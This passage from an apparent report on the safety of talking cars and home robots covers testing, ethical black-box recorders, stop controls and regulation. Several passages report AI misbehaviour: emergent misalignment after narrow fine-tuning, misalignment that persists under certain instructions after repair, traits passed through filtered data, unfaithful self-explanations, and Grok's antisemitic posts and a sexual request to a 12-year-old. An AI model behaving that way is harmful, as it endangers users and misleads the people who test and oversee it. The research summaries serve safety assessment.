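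Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that results depend on the model, the training setup and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model can learn the task without becoming misaligned if training stops early, whereas Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work. The 20% figure shows that the effect can occur, but not how often a particular car or robot would misbehave.

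Adding images can make the problem worse. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small Gemma model, from the family that Google uses for its on-robot movement model, to give racist answers about photographs of faces. They then asked it unrelated questions and scored the worst of three answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores being worse. The average was 70.7 for questions with pictures and 41.2 for text-only questions. With the lightest training, the text score was 1.2, close to normal, while the picture score was 39.1. The paper also reports 39.1 for a different experiment, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Still, a maker that tests its robot's assistant only in text could miss most of the damage.

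No published experiment appears to have applied this kind of narrow harmful training to a model that controls a car or robot and then measured its driving or its handling of objects. The step from harmful answers to harmful movement is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, because many vision-language-action models start from a language model and keep using its parameters. The work of Li and colleagues suggests a reason for doubt, since the format of joint positions is very different from that of chat text. A maker could find out by fine-tuning the assistant's character and then repeating its tests of dangerous and safe tasks that involve the same movements.

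Persona vectors are equally unproven in robots. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) altered activations associated with "red" and "yellow" in a robot model, but this did not consistently move the arm towards packets of that colour. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) had better results with patterns taken from a robot's own successful and failed attempts. Engineers may therefore learn little about movement from a vector derived from words, and should derive one from recorded movements as well.

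### One character in several bodies

Grok already runs on phones and in cars, and EVXL speculated that it could provide conversation for Tesla's Optimus robot. An owner might then talk to the same character in machines with very different abilities.

In 2019 Michal Luria and colleagues had people act out scenes with agents in four arrangements: one agent for each body, one agent in all bodies, one agent that moves between bodies, and several agents in one body. People accepted an agent that followed them between devices more readily than several agents sharing one body. *'I am both here and there'* (2023), a study of disabled café workers who control several robots, reports that Luria's participants found the shared body confusing and occasionally unsettling, even when they only watched others use it. They also disliked the unequal power it created.

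Samantha Reig and colleagues used a similar method in 2020 with service robots that served several people at once. Participants met a robot with a single service agent, personal agents that moved into the robot from other devices, and agents that shared the robot. The researchers saw promise both in agents moving between devices and in agents sharing a robot. However, acted scenes show first reactions, and nobody in them had to rely on the robot in a dangerous situation.

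When a familiar character moves to a new body, it can mislead people about what it can do there. Someone whose phone assistant has always understood her may expect the same voice in a robot to know which bottles are dangerous. The character should state what it can and cannot do in the new body, and permissions the owner gave it on the phone should not carry over automatically. *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026) cites a review that found a lack of safety guidelines for such systems.

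Giving one machine two voices might help people understand it. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) compares a robot with one character, a robot whose two characters share full control, and a robot whose characters each control different parts. In a car, one voice could belong to the assistant and another to the driving software, so passengers know which they are hearing. Luria's results suggest that makers should test whether two voices confuse people before selling such a machine.

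### Attachment and dependence

People can find it hard to lose a character they like. In December 2024 Embodied, the American company that made the children's robot Moxie, announced that it was closing because a funding round had failed. Moxie needed the company's servers to converse, so parents who had paid about $800 had to tell their children that it would soon stop talking. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers.

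Buyers should ask before buying what will still work if the maker goes out of business. A car must keep driving safely, and a household robot should at least be able to put down what it is holding. The maker of a companion robot can also promise a notice period, so that a family or care home has time to prepare.

Companion robots can help lonely or elderly people, though the evidence is limited. In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues published the largest trial of Paro, a robotic seal that does not talk, which covered 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Residents with Paro were more engaged than those with a similar plush toy, but the groups did not differ on one standard measure of agitation. Studies of robots with language models have been smaller, and the reported samples in those that Ashok and colleagues reviewed ranged from 13 to 50 people.

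The best evidence about dependence comes from chatbots without bodies. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Voice conversations at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. The study could not establish that heavy use caused this, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. A maker of companion robots could record how much time users spend with the robot and with other people, and treat a fall in time with other people as a warning.

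Users' attachment to a robot gives its maker a commercial reason to keep them talking to it. Attachment can also weaken oversight, because an owner who is fond of a robot may hesitate to switch it off or report a fault. Assessors can test for this hesitation by asking users to switch off a robot while it objects in its usual friendly voice.

A character may also produce material unsuitable for children. In October 2025 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Toronto mother had heard Grok ask her 12-year-old son for nude pictures during a conversation about football in the family's Tesla. She said the adult mode was off, although the children's mode was not on either. Tesla's later European menu included children's modes with age-appropriate content, according to The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners*.

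A children's mode protects a child only if someone remembers to select it. No mode should allow the car to make sexual requests to minors, and the car can default to the children's mode when it detects a child's voice. Testers should talk to each character, including the adult ones, as a child ordinarily would, because a child can tap the wrong name on a screen.

### Why an update can invalidate earlier tests

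A test result applies only to the combination of model, personality and memory that was tested. In June 2026 xAI began sending a new model, Grok V9-Medium, to Tesla's connected cars, according to Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026). The update replaced the assistant but not the driving system, so earlier driving tests still applied. But even if the owner heard the same voice, earlier tests of how Grok interpreted destination requests had been run on the old model.

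Changing the standing instructions can be just as serious. On 8 July 2025, days before Grok arrived in Tesla's cars, the version on X praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update that had restored old instructions, not the underlying model, and said the fault lasted 16 hours. Everyone who used that version of Grok was exposed to the same fault at once, as a whole fleet of cars would be after a faulty update.

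A new memory format can also alter behaviour. Suppose the old version stored "prefers a gentle style" as text about driving, and the new one copies it into a field that sets the assistant's tone of voice. The car may then speak more politely but brake harder. Before releasing such a change, the maker should convert a sample of real or realistic memories and check that the machine behaves as it did before.

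A robot's personality can change without an update. Liu and colleagues' robot dog revised its goals each night from the day's events. In simulation, resting made up 14.5% of the Lazy version's actions on the first day and 49.8% on the third. This change was an improvement, since all five versions ran their batteries flat on the first day and none did on the third. But an assessor who tested only on the first day would have approved behaviour that had changed by the third.

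Each personality needs tests under its own standing instructions, because retesting only with neutral instructions can miss a fault. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on harmless examples to repair the model. Misaligned answers to the usual questions fell to about 0.1%, but the rate was 0.41% with instructions that resembled the original coding task. An assessor would need about 730 trials with those instructions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer.

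Makers that train a small on-board model on a larger model's output should test the small one too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned when trained on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, even when researchers have removed numbers with sinister associations. So filtering the training data is not enough to show that the small model is safe.

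### How many trials five personalities need

The 3/*n* rule for spoken commands comes from a short calculation, which also shows what several personalities add. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be no more than 5% when *p* is at the limit she hopes to rule out:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

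The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If one failure occurs, showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials in all instead of 30,000.

| Claim, with a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| One personality, with 95% confidence | 30,000 |
| Five personalities, each with 95% confidence | 150,000 |
| Five personalities, with 95% confidence that all five claims are true | 230,000 |
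| Every pairing of five personalities with five driving profiles, each with 95% confidence | 750,000 |

A maker might try to save work by spreading 30,000 trials evenly across the five personalities. That supports a claim about their average failure rate, but it can miss one bad personality. If four never fail and the fifth fails once in 2,000 trials, the average is 1 in 10,000, so a test with no failures does not rule out a personality that fails at five times the limit.

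### Reducing the work

Running the character and the controller as separate programs reduces the number of tests the most, because the controller then needs only one set of tests for all characters. The maker can check each character's requests using recorded speech, without moving a car.

Testing every version on the same recorded commands and scenes saves work when the maker changes a personality or model. Software compares the resulting function calls or movements, so people need to judge only the cases that differ. If 30,000 independent cases show no difference, the two versions probably disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the old version has a proven failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the new version's rate would then be below 2 in 10,000. That is a weaker guarantee than a full retest, and it does not cover situations missing from the test suite. Several makers could share a suite if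 an independent body kept some cases secret so that nobody could train on them.

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. The maker sends the update to a small part of the fleet first and waits before continuing, as Tesla did when it gave version 15 to early-access owners in November. If each of 1.7 million cars receives five spoken commands a day, as assumed earlier, a first stage of 1% would produce 85,000 commands daily. An update that misinterprets one command in 10,000 would then cause 8 or 9 errors on the first day, compared with 850 across the whole fleet. The maker would almost certainly see the problem within a day, if the cars record such errors.

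A very rare fault, one that causes harm once in 10 million commands, would cause harm only about once every four months in the same first stage. Few makers will wait that long, so they need to test for such faults in simulation and on closed tracks before the first stage begins. The first owners to get the software should also resemble the other owners, because enthusiasts who volunteer for new software may watch the road more closely than the average driver and may rarely choose the children's modes.

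## Keeping records and being able to intervene

Releasing an update in stages protects people only if the maker can find out what went wrong in the first few machines to receive it. That requires records of what each machine heard, retrieved, planned and did. People nearby also need a way to stop a machine when the maker is not there.

### What to record

An investigator needs at least these entries to reconstruct an event:

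- sensor data, including camera images and the measured position of each joint or wheel
- the sound from the microphones, and the text the recognition software made of it
- every memory entry the software retrieved, with its source and the date it entered the memory
- the reasoning trace, if the model writes one
- the movement the controller commanded, stored separately from the movement that followed
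- each override by the safety monitor, and the limit that triggered it
- each human intervention, whether by voice, button, pedal or remote control
- the version of every model, together with the standing instructions, personality and settings in use

These entries need times from one clock, because an investigator often has to know which of two events came first. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or 12 seconds a week. If the server that recognises speech runs 12 seconds ahead of the robot, the combined log may show the robot turning on a tap before anyone asked for water. The recorder should therefore use its own clock to mark when each entry arrives, and also keep the time reported by the program that sent it.

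Some movement models, such as π0, start each movement from random noise. To replay a decision exactly, the maker also has to store that noise or the number used to generate it.

### Why the machine's own account is not a record

After an accident, people will ask the machine what happened. The answer depends on what is in its language model's input at the time of the question. If the input lacks the memory entry or tap position that mattered, the model may make up a plausible one. The wording of the question can also influence the answer, and an update may have replaced the model since the accident. Even an explanation given at the time of the accident may be unfaithful, as the tests of driving models showed.

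Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who drafted a transparency standard for autonomous systems, had a similar concern. *IEEE P7001* (2021) describes a disagreement over whether a plain log is enough or people also need an explanation in context. The system has to generate that explanation, which can introduce bias or error. The machine's spoken answers still belong in the log, but as evidence of what it told people.

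### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. Once the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

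By default, the recorder saves joint positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera picture every 10 seconds. It saves commands and replies as they occur. It has separate fields for the commanded joint position and the position reached, and a field for each decision, with an optional reason.

The draft lists the ability to answer "Why did you just do that?" as one benefit of the recorder. According to a footnote, however, the robot would have to read its own recorder to answer, which breaks the one-way rule. A separate copy would probably solve this, since the robot could answer from the copy while investigators kept the original.

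The draft needs more detail for a robot that converses and remembers. In the two seconds between records, a model that sends 50 commands a second issues 100, and a hand moving at half a metre a second travels a metre. The draft has no standard field for retrieved memories, safety-monitor overrides or the identity of a remote operator. Makers can add their own fields, but an investigator would then face a different format for each brand. Nearly all the operational fields are also optional. A digital signature would be safer than the draft's non-cryptographic checksum, which reveals accidental damage but not deliberate editing, because anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum.

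The length of the recording matters more for a machine with persistent memory, because a false memory may enter it weeks before causing harm. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). Makers should keep changes to memory in a separate, longer log, which takes little space because it is mostly text.

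Even the full record is small enough to store. The 2022 draft's example picture takes about 300 kilobytes, so saving one every 10 seconds takes 2.7 gigabytes a day. Uncompressed speech-quality audio adds about 2.8 gigabytes, and commanded and actual positions for 30 joints, recorded 50 times a second, add 1.0 gigabyte. At 6.5 gigabytes a day, 256 gigabytes of storage would last more than five weeks. Privacy is a better reason than storage space to keep less, because the file would contain everything people say near the robot. A maker can encrypt the file and, unless someone reports an incident, overwrite it after a day or two.

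A recorder can also fail. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out a warehouse accident involving a powered exoskeleton. Two investigators who had not watched it then interviewed the witnesses and read the log, which held 12 values a second. Every value fell to zero, from which they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not determine whether the wearer had pushed a colleague earlier. The log showed no arm movement, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of it. A broken connection can also produce zeros, so a recorder should have its own battery and mark which readings are missing.

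### The levels of IEEE 7001

The engineering body IEEE adopted the transparency standard as IEEE 7001-2021. It covers automated driving systems, assisted living robots and some chatbots, according to *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024). It grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe sets these levels for two of the groups.

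| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor data, user commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions |
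| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

A maker can comply by reaching level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a suitable manual but no recorder could comply. An assessor should therefore ask what level the robot reaches for each group. A household robot that handles hot water should reach level 5 for investigators, which includes everything in the lower levels.

Under Level 4, the maker of a machine that uses a language model could still log the model's reasoning trace as the "reason" for an action without showing that the trace influenced it. The draft also describes the recorder only in general terms, so none of these levels specifically requires logging retrieved memories or the personality in use.

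### What vehicle recorders leave out

One of the two kinds of recorder in cars, the event data recorder, stores data from a short period around a crash. Under the UN regulation for cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, this data does not include the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, or the date and time. This protects privacy but makes the crash record hard to match with an assistant's log on a remote server.

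The second kind is for automated driving. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends time-stamped entries when the system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or starts a fallback response. It also recommends recording detailed data on the car's motion and sensors around events such as collisions. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that this helps establish whether the system or a person was responsible for driving at the time. The UN's vehicle-rules forum endorsed the guidance in June 2025. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the guidance's contents have since moved into annexes of the planned regulation on automated driving.

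The items listed for these records cover how the car moved and who was driving, but not what a passenger said or how the assistant interpreted it. If a car turns across a cycle lane after someone says "turn right here", the recorder may show the turn but not the request. A near miss may not trigger detailed recording. Makers of conversational cars should therefore save the words, the function call and the controller's response together whenever a spoken request changes the car's path.

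### An invented incident

Suppose a woman asks her home robot for the "nice and toasty" bath that Rachman and colleagues imagined in a care home. The robot should fill the bath at 38 °C, but the water is 60 °C, and she scalds her feet as she steps in. Four different faults could have caused this, and the microphone recording would be the same for all of them, but the other entries in the robot's log would differ.

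| Entry | Misheard word | Wrong memory | Bad plan | Badly executed movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised text | "nice at sixty" | "nice and toasty" | "nice and toasty" | "nice and toasty" |
| Memory retrieved | None | "Likes water at 60 °C" | None | None |
| Planned temperature | 60 °C | 60 °C | 60 °C | 38 °C |
| Commanded tap position | Hot only | Hot only | Hot only | Mixed |
| Measured tap position | Hot only | Hot only | Hot only | Hot only |

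A log of the robot's movements alone could identify only the last fault. An investigator has to compare the sound with the text to find a misheard word, so Winfield and colleagues want robots to store both. The source of the memory entry also matters because it might show that the woman's son had asked for water at 60 °C three weeks earlier, to soak a roasting tin. In the last column, the gripper slipped and left the tap on hot. If the commanded position had also been "hot only" despite a plan for 38 °C, the fault would lie in the step that turns the plan into movement.

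Several faults can contribute to the same accident. Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, which tests whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. The maker can delete the memory entry and rerun the planner with the stored inputs and software versions. If the planned temperature drops to 38 °C, the entry was a cause. This replay is stronger evidence than a reasoning trace that mentions the memory, though the trace is a useful lead.

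The investigator also has to explain why nothing prevented the harm. Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional accident in which an elderly woman falls while reaching for a high cupboard. The robot did not cause the fall, but it failed to raise the alarm because it had lost its connection to the home's central hub and its sensors were damaged, almost certainly by disinfectant. In the bath case, the log should show whether the robot measured the water temperature before the woman stepped in, and whether a temperature limit was active.

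In 2020 Winfield and colleagues found no robot equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators, so an owner might have to rely on the manufacturer. Owners should be able to export the robot's log themselves, with a digital signature that shows nobody has altered it.

### Stopping the machine

If the woman shouts "stop", her robot should react without waiting for a language model to interpret the word. A small program on the robot can listen for "stop" and a few similar words and signal the controller directly. If this takes 0.3 seconds, the robot's hand, moving at half a metre a second, travels 15 centimetres before the robot reacts. With the two-second server delay assumed earlier, it would travel a metre. The program will sometimes react to a television, but an unnecessary pause usually does little harm as long as the robot pauses safely.

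A spoken stop command doesn't work if the user cannot speak loudly enough. In the fictional accident, Rose was too weak after her fall for the robot to detect her voice from more than two metres away. She had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would not have worked because it used the same hub. If a spoken stop and a wireless button each fail once in 20 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 400. That rises to at least once in 50 if both depend on a hub that is down 2% of the time. The button should therefore have its own radio link, and the robot should stop safely if that link breaks.

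A physical switch on the robot avoids the radio link, but someone has to reach it, and cutting the power can be dangerous. A robot that balances on two legs falls when its motors lose power. The top of a rigid, uniform pole of length *L* that topples from upright hits the floor at

*v* = √(3*gL*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.6 metres, that is 6.9 metres a second, or about 25 kilometres an hour. A robot's legs would probably fold and its head would land more slowly, but a child beside it could still be badly hurt.

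The main stop control on a walking robot should therefore end the task while keeping the robot balanced, then let it sit or kneel before the power goes off. This fails if the balance software is at fault, so the robot also needs a way to cut the power at once. Machines that hold or support people need particular care. After the mock accident, the investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load when it loses power. Likewise, a robot helping someone out of a bath should not lock its arms or let go.

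A car's equivalent is a manoeuvre to a safe halt, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The car slows down, warns other traffic and, if it can, leaves the lane. A car braking gently from 108 kilometres an hour, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop, so it will not stop immediately when a passenger says "stop" on a motorway. The car also needs working sensors and somewhere to pull over. In a tunnel or roadworks, it may have to stop in a live lane, where another vehicle can hit it.

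### The standard for robots that must balance

ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. When the project was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, said existing standards left a gap because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around.

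ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, said in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She said they aimed to publish it in about May 2028, and named falling after a loss of power as one of the new hazards. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March to adopt the document as a European and German standard.

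Humanoid robots may start working near people before the standard appears. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by about April 2028. Until the standard appears, buyers have to ask makers for their own evidence of what happens when a robot loses power.

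The standard doesn't cover a robot in someone's home, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. A maker that cites it for a household robot may be using sensible methods, but cannot claim the standard was written for that use.

### When a person operates the robot

1X offers remote help with tasks that its robot NEO has not learned. The owner schedules a session in an app, and an employee at the company's California headquarters takes control. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that this employee, a stranger to the owner, sees and hears inside the home through the robot's cameras and microphones. BGR estimates that NEO will probably need such help with any task that takes more than 30 seconds.

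The employee can take over only at the owner's request, and the owner can end the session at any time. The robot's ears glow blue while an operator has permission to take over. 1X also lets owners opt out of some data collection from the video feed. This is how the company describes the arrangements, and without confirmed deliveries, nobody outside it has been able to check how they work in ordinary homes.

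The owner's consent does not cover everyone the robot can see. A visitor may not know what blue ears mean, and a blind resident cannot see them. The light also does not show whether a person or the software is moving the arm at a given moment. BGR describes no separate signal for speech, so someone could confide in the familiar assistant while an employee listens. 1X could reduce this confusion by having NEO say aloud when each session starts and ends, and by making any operator who speaks sound different from the assistant.

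The log should show who controlled each movement and when control passed to someone or something else. In the bath incident, a remote operator could have turned the tap to hot, and a record of the movements alone might look the same as if the robot had followed a bad plan. Testers should also end a session or cut the connection while the robot is carrying something hot, to check that it puts the object down safely.

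### Asking drivers why they took over

Version 14 of Tesla's FSD prompted drivers to give a reason each time they took over. A menu offering "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other" stayed on the screen until the driver chose one, though it did not appear during phone calls. Tesla removed the menu in November 2026 with version 15, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Teslarati could not establish whether Tesla did so because owners complained or because it no longer needed the answers.

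The change makes FSD more pleasant to use and removes a distraction just after the driver has taken control. The answers were also unreliable, since many annoyed owners said they always pressed "Critical". If 20 of every 1,000 takeovers were truly critical, and drivers reported all of them correctly but also pressed "Critical" for a fifth of the other 980, Tesla would receive 216 critical reports. Only about 9% of those would be genuine.

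Teslarati's writer expects Tesla's software to work out the cause without the menu. Camera and pedal data can show that a driver braked beside a parked van, but not whether she had seen a child's feet beneath it or just wanted to stop for coffee. If the car missed the child, its data may contain no sign of the danger, and the driver's reason would be the best evidence of it.

Tesla could recover much of this information by asking drivers about a small random sample of takeovers once the car has parked, with the option to skip the question. A conversational assistant could ask "Why did you take over?" and store the answer in the driver's own words beside the sensor data. Drivers would probably answer more carefully if asked once a month instead of after every takeover.

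## Establishing which rules apply and who is answerable

The law determines who had to make a machine safe and who pays if it was not. No major jurisdiction has a single law for machines that both talk and move. A talking car falls under vehicle law because it drives, under rules for chat systems because it converses, and under data protection law because it collects and stores information about its users. For a talking home robot, machinery or consumer product law replaces vehicle law. Different authorities enforce these rules, and none of them has to assess the machine as a whole.

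| | Talking car | Talking home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | UN Regulation 171 if a driver supervises; draft UN Regulation 185 if nobody does; federal safety standards in the United States | EU Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, or EU rules for household appliances and consumer products |
| Conversation | EU AI Act; China's rules on human-like interaction and California's companion chatbot law, if the assistant acts as a companion | The same |
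| Personal data | EU General Data Protection Regulation and Data Act | The same, with visitors and children more often in view |

### "Turn right here" under the UN rules

In Europe an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is the main text for cars with a supervising driver, and covers systems that both steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. The details here come from its original version, which countries have since begun to amend.

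The Regulation applies the same rules to spoken commands as to any others. The system may carry out a driver-requested manoeuvre only if the driver has explicitly commanded it and it is safe. "Turn right here" could count as a command if the driver says it, but not if a passenger does, so a car that cannot tell their voices apart would have trouble complying with the rule. If the system proposes the manoeuvre and asks the driver to confirm, it must show the request visually, even if it also asks aloud.

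Two provisions limit what the car may carry over from earlier trips. The assistance must be off at the start of each trip, whatever the driver chose last time, and the driver may not set a default margin above the speed limit. The rules on explanations are weaker. Messages must be unambiguous and help the driver understand what the system is about to do, but the car does not have to give reasons, let alone reasons that reflect how it made its decision.

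The system does not have to ensure that a manoeuvre ordered by the driver is legal. A driver who tells the car to turn the wrong way into a one-way street is answerable for the offence, even if the car could have read the sign.

A draft set of amendments would let the system start manoeuvres by itself on ordinary roads, including while the driver's hands are off the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway objected that this may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments adds uses and does not correct safety faults.

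On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a regulation specifically for cars that drive without supervision, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Makers will need a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) and a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life.

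The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles are not yet in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as approved. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to draft Regulation 185, which fails if more than a fifth of them do and otherwise takes effect at the end of January 2027. It covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so it will not apply to walking robots.

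### Tesla's European approval

Tesla's supervised system needed an exemption because parts of it do not fit the existing rules. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation allows exemptions if the maker shows that the new technology is at least as safe as the rules require. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted the approval on 10 April 2026. It was valid only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could recognise it individually.

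In November, Italy became the twelfth country to allow the system. Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that the twelve countries have close to 30% of the EU's population. In Europe, Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany's transport ministry criticised the old name as misleading.

Approval for the whole EU needs votes from 15 member states that together have 65% of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. On 3 December Elon Musk told shareholders that approval would "probably" come in December, Teslarati reported. Germany supports a quick approval. France has raised concerns about speeding, driver attention and complicated city traffic, and Sweden wants more scrutiny of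 how the system sets its speed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla’s Europe FSD Push Gains Momentum After Germany Backs Quicker EU Approval*.

RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 RDW test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It also reports that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres since approval "without any relevant incidents". If that count of zero is complete, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that such incidents happen less than once in 8 million kilometres. But RDW does not define "relevant", and it withholds some of the evidence because Tesla considers it commercially sensitive.

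ETSC disputes RDW's claim that the system benefits road safety. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports the claim and that footage from Dutch roads shows new risks. ETSC also cites a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW responds that it checked how Tesla collected the data and that its own experts reviewed the statistics. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the data.

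RDW also warns that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable, so neither American investigations nor Tesla's American collision figures establish whether the European version is safe.

The vote will affect other carmakers too. If the EU authorises the exemption, the European Commission must propose changing Regulation 171 to match, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objects that a committee would make such a decision in private.

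### Does a new personality or language model need fresh approval?

RDW does not mention Grok or spoken commands in either of its two explanations of the approval. Neither RDW nor Tesla appears to have said publicly whether replacing the assistant would affect the approval. Part of the answer is in Regulation 171.

The Regulation defines a vehicle type by the design of its assistance system and by other features that significantly influence that system's performance. The maker must notify the authority of every change to an approved type, and the authority can then extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. The safety assessment also covers links from outside systems that act on the assisted steering or speed control.

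| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| New voice or character with no link to the driving system | No notification, unless it interferes with warnings to the driver |
| New language model that can set destinations | Unclear, because the car follows the route but the model commands no manoeuvre |
| First release of spoken driving commands | Notification, because a new link acts on the driving |
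| New language model behind existing spoken commands | Unclear, because the link stays the same but the commands sent through it may change |

The last row shows the most important gap. A sensible authority would treat the new model as part of the link and ask for the comparison tests described earlier, using recorded commands. A maker could reply that the controller still checks every request, which is a good argument if the controller can reject all the unsafe ones.

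An assessor can find out whether the maker considered an update relevant to a system's approval. Each approved system has a software identification number, or the maker declares the system's software versions to the authority instead. If neither changes when the maker replaces the language model, the maker has decided that the new model is irrelevant to the approval, and the assessor can ask the maker to explain that decision.

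Authorities review changes in driving behaviour. In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the car may exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). This lowered the maximum in a 50 km/h zone from 75 to 55 km/h.

### Crash reports and investigations in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect. It learns about crashes partly through a standing order, whose 2025 version covers serious crashes in which driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under Regulation 171, a maker must notify the authority only if the system was on at impact or within the previous 5 seconds.

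The difference matters for a car that takes spoken requests. If the car misunderstands one and heads for the wrong exit, the startled driver might take over, switch the system off and crash ten seconds later. The American order would cover a serious crash of this kind, but the European rule would not. Neither specifically requires information about what anyone had said to the car.

NHTSA has two investigations into Tesla's FSD. One began in October 2025 and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report reposted by 天天值得买 (2026), *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. The other examines whether the car detects glare, dust and other causes of poor visibility and warns the driver in time. NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and it covers about 3.2 million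 cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

NHTSA is also considering a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla robotaxis in school zones, but has not yet opened an investigation. It has until about 21 January 2027 to decide, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. It has separately required Tesla to explain under oath how the Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, meets federal safety standards.

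Individual crashes show why a driver's account needs checking. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, and its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Digital Trends notes that nobody had independently confirmed this, and that police said driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. In another crash, which was fatal, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

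### Which product rules cover a robot

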